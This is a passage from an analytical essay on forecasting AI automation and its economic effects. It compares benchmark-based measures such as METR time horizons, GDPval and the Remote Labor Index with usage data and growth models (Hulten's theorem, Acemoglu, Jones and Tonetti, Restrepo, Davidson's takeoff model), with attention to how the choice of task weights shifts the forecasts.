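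That changes the forecast dates too. If we start with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and extend each trend until the horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours, the old list gives March 2028 and the new one gives September 2027. The models are the same in both cases, so the six-month difference comes from revising the list.

Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that scales every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, whereas adding tasks that suit newer models better than older ones changes it.

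A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through this range after 2023, so a trend fitted from that year might be too fast to extend to longer tasks.

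Comparing doubling times across two sets of tasks is even riskier. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks. Yet this speed comes largely from the flat curve. The doubling time is:

doubling time = b × log₁₀2 / d

The log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by *b* when a task takes ten times as long and rise by *d* each year. For the best models in the study, *b* is 0.308 and *d* is 0.411, which gives a doubling time of 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues put *b* at 1.08 in METR's original data. With that steeper curve and the same *d*, the doubling time is 9.5 months.

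The same progress therefore looks 3.5 times faster on one set of tasks than on the other. Mertens and colleagues know this and prefer to measure progress by the yearly change in success rates.

### When the longest tasks run out

Estimating a time horizon requires tasks that models fail. By early 2026, the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks in METR's suite, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but the upper end of its confidence interval was 60 hours. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the data could hardly distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 50-hour one.

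At that point a few tasks carry a lot of weight, however the formula adjusts for family size. METR tried removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, in case models had seen them during training. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the drop came from five machine learning tasks at which the model was unusually good. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

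The evidence for human completion times is also weakest for the longest tasks. In the 228-task version, 31 tasks take at least eight hours. METR had human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's results for newer models on a new suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Two more doublings would bring it to about a month around the middle of 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching that length was mid-2029. Much of the two-year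 difference must come from faster progress, but the suite has also changed, and the two effects are hard to separate.

The new suite also contains more open-ended tasks, on which models do much worse. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures will barely change the forecast of someone who gives such tasks 5% of the weight, but a forecaster who thinks AI research can't proceed without good judgment should treat the tasks as possible bottlenecks.

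### Horizons inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style figures are not direct METR measurements, because Naam converted them from scores on an index of many benchmarks.

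A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach a given horizon on OpenAI's internal work about a year and a half after the METR-style date. The delay would be longer if the internal horizon keeps growing more slowly, as Naam found it did between June and October 2026.

Part of the gap might come from how people measured the human times. If the companies used the times of employees who know the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference METR found between contractors' and maintainers' times could account for much of it. That wouldn't make the internal figures wrong, since a company deciding whether to hand work to AI cares about how long its own staff would take.

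### Tests built around money or mental abilities

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for which OpenAI chose occupations based on economic size. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Within those sectors, the team favored desk occupations with a large total wage bill. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience.

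OpenAI chose GDPval's 44 occupations by their economic importance, but economic size matters much less after that. The public part of GDPval has 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation. Averaging across these tasks gives an occupation with a million workers about the same weight as one with fifty thousand. A GDPval score therefore weights occupations by their number of tasks, and isn't a share of GDP or even of the wages in those occupations.

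In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were approaching expert performance and that scores were rising roughly in a straight line. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026. Extending the line would have given a fairly accurate date for models matching experts on the test, but not for AI doing those 44 jobs, because the test leaves out all the physical work and most of the messier desk work.

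*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measured how often a system's work was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its November 2026 launch announcement.

This headline score counts every project equally. Mazeika and colleagues also measured dollars earned, which weights each project by its price. Suppose a test had nine $100 logos and one $9,100 animation. A system that could make all the logos but not the animation would complete 90% of the projects and earn 9% of the money. The share of money earned is a much better measure of how much freelance income is at stake. If the cheaper projects are also the easier ones, a forecast based on dollars will give a later date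 than one based on the number of projects completed.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is large, but two scores aren't enough to determine a trend. A straight line through them reaches 90% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve reaches it in late summer 2027. The 41.3% score also depends heavily on one model, since Anthropic's announcement reported only about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Both dates apply only to work that clients can buy as a finished project, which excludes most of what an ordinary employee does.

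*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, weights mental abilities rather than tasks. It gives 10% to each of ten abilities, including mathematics, visual processing, speed and the storage of long-term memories. A score of 100% means an AI matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but they badly understate the importance of memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions could count as generally intelligent. Under equal weights, that defect lowers the score by at most ten points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the related objection that a plain average lets a strong ability compensate for a missing one. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero averages 90%, but it would score zero if the ten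 scores were multiplied together.

Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A straight line through their total scores reaches 100% in early 2029, but the total could rise to 90% without any progress on memory. This weakness also makes the models less useful at work. Dwarkesh Patel, for example, kept paying a person to rewrite transcripts because of it.

| Test | What it includes | What counts equally | Recent result |
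|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, Mertens and colleagues | O\*NET tasks that a language model could speed up | Each rated answer | Over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (third quarter of 2025) |
| Time horizon | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Each task, with less weight in large families | About a working week (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Desk work from 44 occupations | Each task | GPT-5.2 level with experts (February 2026) |
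| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | Each project, or each dollar | 41.3% of projects (November 2026) |
| AGI score | Ten mental abilities | Each ability | 57% for GPT-5 (2025) |

### What people use Claude for

Usage records cover people's own work rather than artificial tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, matches conversations to O\*NET tasks. In the first report, from early 2025, 36% of jobs had at least a quarter of their tasks in the records. By January 2026, the figure was 49%.

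This measure weights tasks equally within each job and jobs equally across the economy. A job with 14 tasks, such as massage therapy, qualifies once four of them appear in the records, even if those four take up only half an hour a day. The 49% figure also comes from pooling the records of several reports. A task that appeared once stays on the list, so the figure can rise as records accumulate but can't fall if people stop using Claude for that task.

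If the share of jobs in which people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks kept rising by 13 points a year, it would pass 90% in early 2029. That wouldn't show that Claude had done those tasks well, or that anyone had stopped doing them by hand.

Anthropic's "effective AI coverage" deals with some of these problems. For each task in the records, it multiplies the share of working time by Claude's success rate, then adds up the results:

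effective coverage = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₖpₖ

Here *s* is a task's time share, *p* is the success rate, and *k* is the number of the job's tasks that appear in the records. If a task fills 60% of the day and Claude succeeds at it 70% of the time, the task adds 42 points.

Data entry workers move up under this measure. Only two of their nine tasks appear in the records, but one of them, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of their day, and AI usually does it successfully. Microbiologists move down because the records include about half of their tasks but not the hands-on laboratory work that takes most of their time. Time weights produced the same kinds of reversal for actuaries and forest workers.

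The measure is a big improvement on counting tasks, but much of the evidence comes from Claude, which estimated the time shares and judged from the conversations whether it had succeeded. It could easily rate as successful an answer that the user later found useless. Users also tend to bring work they expect Claude to handle, so its success rate is probably higher than it would be on a random sample of the same tasks.

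"Observed exposure", another Anthropic measure, combines the 2023 exposure ratings with data on which of the exposed tasks people bring to Claude for work. Tasks count for more when people hand them over than when they work through them with Claude, and are then weighted by time. This makes it closer to a measure of automation than the original ratings. But it depends on adoption, so a low score might mean that AI can't do a job or just that few people have tried using it.

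No measure built on Claude alone can separate those two explanations. Claude is especially popular with programmers, and the records don't cover people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or a company's own model. A hospital that bans outside chatbots doesn't appear in them, even if Claude could do half its paperwork. If a large employer switched from ChatGPT to Claude, measured coverage could rise without any change in what AI can do or how much work people give it.

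## What task weights mean in models of economic growth

Test scores and usage records can show that AI does a task well, but they don't measure how much the economy gains as a result. To estimate that gain, economists usually weight tasks by cost. A task's cost share is the fraction of all production costs spent on it, including workers' pay, machines and software. It is broader than the wage share, which includes only pay.

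Tasks are weighted by cost because spending shows what a little more of something is worth to a business, without anyone having to judge whether accounting, say, is more important than cleaning. A firm that pays an accountant $50 for an extra hour presumably expects to get at least $50 of value from it. If accounting makes up 5% of the firm's costs and becomes 1% more productive, the firm can produce the same accounts and save about 0.05% of its total costs.

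Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, extends this reasoning to the whole economy:

percentage gain in output = cost share × percentage gain in the task's productivity

It holds regardless of how the tasks fit together, provided that markets are competitive and the improvement is small. The requirement that the improvement be small is a problem for forecasts of transformative AI.

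### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate what AI will add to productivity over ten years. He multiplied three numbers:

productivity gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving

He put the exposed share of the economy at about 20%, and assumed that businesses would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within the decade. Automation would cut the cost of the affected tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.66% over the decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

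Changing any one factor changes the result in proportion:

| Change to the estimate | Exposed share | Profitable share | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Twice as much exposed work | 40% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| All exposed work is worth automating | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI halves the cost of a task | 20% | 23% | 50% | 2.3% |
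| All three changes | 40% | 100% | 50% | 20% |

The weighting affects only the exposed share. In Bouquet and Sheffi's data, switching from hours to wages raises that share by about a sixth at most, which would take Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66% to 0.77%. Disagreements about which tasks are profitable to automate and how much automating them saves can matter far more. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a *year*, about ten times his figure (reported in Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026).

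*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation leaves out the most important channels, especially research. If more fields could make advances by spending on computing power, productivity growth might double, even though research is a small part of the economy. The formula weights research tasks by their current cost, so it misses most of that effect.

The formula also can't describe full automation. If AI did every task for free, all three factors would be 100%, and the formula would give a gain of 100%. That means output would only double, even though production would no longer cost anything.

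### How tasks lose weight as they get cheaper

As AI improves, cost shares change in a way that depends on the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in a task's relative price leads businesses to use only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on it than before. This is typical of complements. For example, a restaurant owner whose bookkeeping becomes nearly free won't do a hundred times as much of it.

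Suppose labor is the only input, workers can move freely between tasks, and the elasticity is 0.5. AI improves a group of tasks that starts with 5% of costs:

| Productivity of the improved tasks | Gain by Hulten's formula | Actual gain in output | Their cost share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| Doubled | 5% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Ten times as high | 45% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
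| Infinite (the tasks are free) | No limit | 10.8% | 0% |

The formula is accurate for the 1% improvement but too inaccurate to use for the tenfold one, because a tenfold improvement shifts most of the improved tasks' cost share to the tasks that have not improved.

The effect is much larger in the other direction, since output would fall by 52% if the same tasks became a hundred times *less* productive. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that complementarity delays the benefits of AI, but that someone who misuses AI to damage one essential part of the economy could do great harm quickly. A small cost share is therefore poor evidence that a task is safe to ignore.

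### What "90% automated" means for output

We can work out the gain from free tasks in two steps. Let *X₁* be the amount of work done on the tasks that AI will make free and *X₂* the amount done on all the others. With an elasticity of 0.5, output *Y* follows:

1/Y = a/X₁ + b/X₂

Here *a* and *b* are constants that reflect how much of each kind of work production needs. The first group's cost share, *s*, equals its term's share of the right-hand side, so a/X₁ = s/Y and b/X₂ = (1 − s)/Y.

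When AI makes the first group of tasks free, *X₁* becomes unlimited and a/X₁ falls to zero. Only (1 − s)/Y remains on the right side of the equation, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

The workers who did those tasks can now move to the others. Since labor is the only cost, the other tasks employed a fraction 1 − s of all workers before and employ everyone now. *X₂* therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and output rises by that factor again. In total:

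new output ÷ old output = 1/(1 − s)²

For any elasticity σ below one, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ) instead of 2. The results are extremely sensitive to it:

| Initial cost share of the free tasks | Elasticity near 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.08 times | 1.11 times | 1.19 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 2,150 times |
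| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 4.6 million times |

A claim that AI will automate 90% of tasks therefore tells us little about growth unless we know how the tasks are weighted. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold if the 90% is a share of costs, but only fourfold if it is a count of tasks that make up half of costs. The choice of weights has a much larger effect here than in Acemoglu's formula.

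Like time shares, cost shares have to be base-year weights. Someone using current costs would find all spending going to tasks that AI can't do, and might conclude that AI hardly matters even if output had risen a hundredfold.

Automating a given share of costs raises output far more when most costs are already automated. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating the first 10% of costs raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it.

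The hundredfold gain rests on some optimistic assumptions, namely that AI needs no expensive computing power, that everyone can do the remaining work, and that land and machines never run short. Annual growth would also depend on how long the gain took. If AI took 30 years to reach 90%, growth would average about 17% a year, but if it took a century, growth would average less than 5%.

Jones and Tonetti's own version of this exercise gives much smaller gains because they hold the input to the other tasks fixed. They assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and that AI becomes infinitely productive at it. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by only 18%, and about half the workforce is left with nothing to do. If those workers all moved to the remaining human tasks, the gain would be about 48%, even without new capital. The 18% measures the initial effect of the bottleneck,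 but is a poor estimate of the gain after a few years.

### Why the slowest tasks set the pace

In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often end up with a smaller share of GDP. Farming and manufacturing have shrunk as a share of GDP, while many services have grown. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that cheap televisions and food are not good substitutes for healthcare and education. Spending therefore moves toward the industries that are hardest to improve.

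*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applied this idea to AI. In its model, production requires many complementary tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Growth can stay modest even after machines automate most tasks, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. But it can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

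The model also helps explain how decades of automation could leave capital's share of income fairly stable. When machines take over a task, the money spent on it goes to capital instead of labor, so capital's share rises. But that share falls when machines get better at the tasks they already do, because those tasks become cheaper. The two effects can roughly cancel out.

### Jones and Tonetti on the past

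Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this process in US data. No official series shows how many tasks businesses had automated in each decade, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each one had been automated over time. They call this their "heroic measurement". For all private business, the estimated automated share was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

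The shares weight every task equally. Jones and Tonetti argue that this is correct in their model, because the productivity terms already include differences in importance. But equal weighting makes the result depend on how ChatGPT divided up the work, and forecasts based on O\*NET counts have the same weakness.

With an elasticity of 0.3, they find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In private business, the gap is 3.6 points. They also estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth through 2023 would not have happened.

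In that scenario, the tasks that machines did in 1950 become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, compared with an actual share of 42% in 2023. Even rapid improvements in those machines add very little. Past growth depended on moving machines to new tasks as well as on making them better.

In this model, a firm automates a task when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings grow as the machine improves. A forecast of when AI will automate a task would therefore give the date when the savings start, which might be years before most of them arrive. The model may understate early gains from AI if a new system suddenly does a task at a fraction of the worker's cost.

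The historical estimates are very sensitive to their inputs. With an elasticity of 0.1, the lost growth is 57% instead of 87%, and with 0.5 it is 134%, so productivity would have fallen. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is twice the true one, machines' estimated lead over people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

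### Jones and Tonetti on the future

To forecast future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation raises output, some of that output funds research, and the resulting ideas make more automation worthwhile. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 would then be 13% higher than with constant growth. That gain was 19% in the January draft and 15% in Jones's slides from May 2026, so the exact number isn't very reliable.

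If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that nothing in the model stops the acceleration. In a faster version in the May slides, growth reaches 13%.

In the private business case of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether AI can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks stay human forever. The economy is so far from automating the last tasks that other tasks still done by people limit growth for the rest of the century. In the expert surveys, by contrast, the last few percent of tasks may explain decades of disagreement.

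Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas, which they approximate as:

feedback = (growth in human productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth accelerates without limit if the feedback is above one, and settles at a steady, possibly high, rate if it is below one.

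Private business has an automation rate of 1.7%, human productivity growth of 0.5% and output growth of 3%. With an elasticity of 0.3, its feedback is just under one. Computers have an automation rate of about 4% and a feedback of about two.

An automation rate of 1.75% would put the feedback for private business at exactly one, the threshold between growth settling and exploding. ChatGPT's estimate of the rate is only 0.05 percentage points from that value. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5, with the other inputs unchanged, would raise the feedback to 1.3. Jones and Tonetti's finding that growth accelerates slowly is much better supported than any conclusion about where growth ends up.

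### Bottleneck and supplementary work

A task's cost share shows how much people spend on it today, but not whether the economy could keep growing without more of it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates these questions by dividing work into two kinds.

Bottleneck work is essential to continued growth. Output can't grow without limit unless the amount of this work does too, or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's possible examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without an extra unit becoming infinitely valuable. The arts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics might be supplementary.

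Restrepo defines AGI as the ability to do every kind of human work with a finite amount of computing power. If the world develops AGI and computing power keeps growing, businesses eventually automate all bottleneck work. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. People may still do some supplementary work, but that doesn't slow growth.

This suggests that a growth forecast should count only bottleneck tasks, giving supplementary work a weight of zero and setting the threshold at 100% of bottleneck work. A system might miss that threshold even if it could do 99% of all work by cost, or meet it without being able to replace a single potter or novelist. Nobody has a list of bottleneck tasks, which makes this weighting hard to apply in practice. Restrepo offers the examples only as illustrations, and says the boundary depends on what people in the future will want.

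Workers still earn wages in this economy because employing them frees computing power for other uses, but employers will pay no more than that computing power is worth. As computing power grows, labor's share of income falls toward zero, even if the average wage is higher than it was before AGI.

The conclusion depends on AI eventually being able to do all the physical work too. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that some essential physical tasks cannot be automated, and finds that labor keeps a constant share of income. This result holds when the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is exactly one. With an elasticity below one, labor's share would rise toward 100% as cognitive work became unlimited, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model when humans still do 3% of tasks.

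If the physical tasks in Bara's example are very hard to automate but not impossible, the outcome is only delayed. He assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, AI automates the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. The figures are rough guesses, but they show how two groups of tasks with equal weight can become automatable 80 years apart.

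### Jobs that one weak task can spoil

Bottlenecks can also occur within a single job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. For example, a well-researched legal brief is worth nothing if it is filed after the deadline. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

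In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. This affects the order in which tasks are automated. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and the quality of each equals the fraction of the day the worker spends on it. A worker who divides the day evenly does each task at a quality of 0.1.

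A machine is worth using for one of these tasks if its quality is at least 0.039. This is much worse than the worker's 0.1, but the time it frees improves the other nine tasks enough to compensate. When only two human tasks remain, the worker does each at a quality of 0.5, and a machine needs a quality of 0.25 to take one over. The worker then spends all day on the last task, at a quality of 1, which the machine has to match. A machine must therefore be about 26 times as good to take over the last task as to take over the first.

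A machine with a quality of 0.3 would therefore do 90% of the tasks in this job and still be far from replacing the worker. Gans and Goldfarb also find that labor income can rise under partial automation, because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They conclude that when tasks are complements, exposure indices, which add up each task's exposure, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

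In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that this depends on the job. A lawyer freed from reviewing documents might spend more time on strategy, and lower prices might attract more clients. But if demand doesn't grow much, firms could employ fewer lawyers. Employment can therefore change very differently in two jobs with the same average exposure to AI.

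The order of tasks can also matter. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several adjacent steps without human involvement. Small improvements in AI can then produce large jumps in productivity, perhaps because one more reliable step connects two runs of automated steps that used to need a person in between. A fixed weight for that step would not capture this effect.

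### Can enough automation remove the limit?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement about growth to bottlenecks. Economists treat them as serious constraints, and AI optimists mostly don't.

Optimists can reasonably reply that bottlenecks hold back growth only while people, who improve slowly, do the essential tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once those tasks no longer need human labor. The post predicts robots that match a typical person at general work by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Limits such as energy would remain, but machines could work on those too.

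This is consistent with the economists' equations. In the worked example, output grows without limit as the free tasks' share of costs approaches 100%. Jones also thinks that automating intelligence could well make growth accelerate. The dispute is mainly about how long the last essential tasks will take to automate. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks growth requires.

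Jones and Tonetti's data can't settle this because their series end between 2017 and 2023 and contain almost nothing about modern AI. But fast progress on cognitive benchmarks is weak evidence about work in kindergartens, and Bayesian Investor's forecast depends on that progress carrying over to physical work.

Another reply is that AI doesn't need to automate the whole economy first. If it automates research, new ideas could remove the other bottlenecks, for example by making robots cheaper. Jones and Tonetti's model already includes automated research, and growth in its main case is still slow because research has bottlenecks too. But in their model ordinary output is the input to research, so research and the rest of the economy become automated together. The model therefore can't represent a world where AI takes over research years before it can do most other work.

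EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* gives a different argument for skepticism. The number of researchers has grown enormously without a matching rise in economic growth, and new ideas face barriers before anyone can use them, such as the clinical trials that a drug still needs even if AI designs it in a day. This is a strong argument against expecting growth to rise in proportion to the number of AI researchers, but a much weaker one against expecting any acceleration.

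### Evidence on the elasticity

Most of the evidence comes from studies of how easily businesses substitute capital for labor. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts the average elasticity at about 0.3 and newer studies that estimate it at between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, because a business can also replace labor by automating more tasks. That supports a value below one but leaves a wide range of possible gains. When 90% of costs disappear, the gain is 27-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 2,150-fold at 0.7.

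Computers offer a more direct test. A modern chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of their income on it. In US private business, the share of income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3%. The fall is stronger evidence for complementarity because it happened even as people found many new uses for computers.

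AI could still differ from earlier computers. Someone has to decide what a spreadsheet should calculate, but an AI agent can increasingly make that decision itself. In the models, this would count as automating another task rather than raising the elasticity. AI could therefore cause very fast growth despite a low elasticity for computers, if it can take over the complementary tasks too.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, focus on the elasticity of substitution between physical work and "intelligence" work, which they define as work that someone could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching therefore count as physical. If the two kinds of work are complements, the benefits of more AI level off. If intelligence work made up 60% of costs in the worked example, output would rise 6.25-fold once that work was free, and even better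 AI would then add nothing until machines could also do physical work. If the two are substitutes, output can keep growing as AI improves.

Kording and Marinescu had no direct estimate of that elasticity, so they used an estimate for capital and labor in manufacturing. This is a reasonable starting point, but how easily machines replace factory workers may be a poor guide to whether a video call can replace a doctor's visit.

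The elasticity may also change as automation spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision and finds that the elasticity between labor and AI falls from above one to below one. AI would at first substitute easily for workers and later complement those who remain. An elasticity measured in the early years of adoption could then be badly wrong once AI does close to 90% of tasks.

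## Growth models that give arrival dates

Most growth models take the pace of automation as given, so they can estimate how automating half of all work would change output, but not when AI will be able to do that work. A smaller group of models also forecasts computing power and uses a rule to convert it into the share of work that is automated.

The best-known example is Davidson's takeoff model, published in June 2023. Its inputs describe the AI of early 2023, so its arrival dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the model still shows clearly where task weights enter such a forecast.

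### How the takeoff model works

The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the calculations that go into training an AI system (counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations) with the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms get the same result from a tenth of the calculations, effective compute rises tenfold. For the world's largest training run:

effective compute = algorithm quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

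Another rule converts effective compute into a share of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess was that 10³² FLOP, with 2020 algorithms, would train AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He estimated that reaching 100% would take 10³⁶ FLOP, 10,000 times as much, but thought the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 100 million.

Output rises with the share of tasks that AI does. If AI does half of all tasks, output at least doubles, and it could rise as much as eightfold under the formula for free tasks with an elasticity of two thirds.

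Higher output then funds larger training runs and more research. Davidson also assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, worth roughly $3 trillion a year. After that, the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips triples every year until it hits a cap. Spending on hardware research grows by 17% a year, and spending on software research by 25%. AI also takes over part of the research, and all of this raises effective compute again.

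With human investment alone, the best-guess run took about 12 years to get from 20% to 100%. Adding this feedback, in which AI automates part of the economy and the research, cut that to about five years.

Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has separate equations for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The separation is necessary because research gets very little weight when tasks are weighted by economic value. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft report, puts spending on hardware research at about $100 billion a year and on AI software research at about $20 billion, which together is around 0.1% of world output. If AI took over all of this research, the automated share of the whole economy would barely move, even though everything else would speed up. Davidson also assumed that research tasks are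 somewhat easier to automate, so AI might do 40% of them by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy.

The published dates differ slightly between write-ups of the model:

| Version | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, one run with best-guess inputs | 2044 | 5 |
| Davidson, median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 2043 | 2.9 |
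| Davidson, median with much lower training requirements | 2033 | 1.7 |
| *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, median | 2045 | 3.6 |

The spread around the medians is very wide. In the runs with a median of 2043, the chance of full automation was 10% by 2029 and only 80% by 2070.

### Where the weights enter

If the tasks AI learns early have larger weights, AI reaches the 20% milestone with less compute. The size of the weights doesn't directly affect the date of full automation, as with any 100% threshold.

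A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose the automated share rises by 20 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, from zero at 10³¹ FLOP to 20% at 10³² and 100% at 10³⁶. Suppose also that compute grows tenfold every two years, which is about Davidson's average for human investment alone. If a different set of weights moves the 20% point to 10³¹ but leaves the 100% point at 10³⁶, the share rises by only 16 points with each tenfold increase.

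To add feedback, suppose AI does the same share *A* of research tasks as of tasks in the economy. Researchers can concentrate on the rest, so progress is 1/(1 − A) times as fast. That gives a speed-up of 1.25 at 20% and 1.7 at 40%, close to the guesses of 1.3 and 1.8 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The table shows how many years after reaching 10³¹ FLOP each milestone arrives:

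| Feedback | 20% point | 20% of tasks | 50% of tasks | 100% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10³² | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| None | 10³¹ | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 |
| AI speeds up research | 10³² | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| AI speeds up research | 10³¹ | 0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

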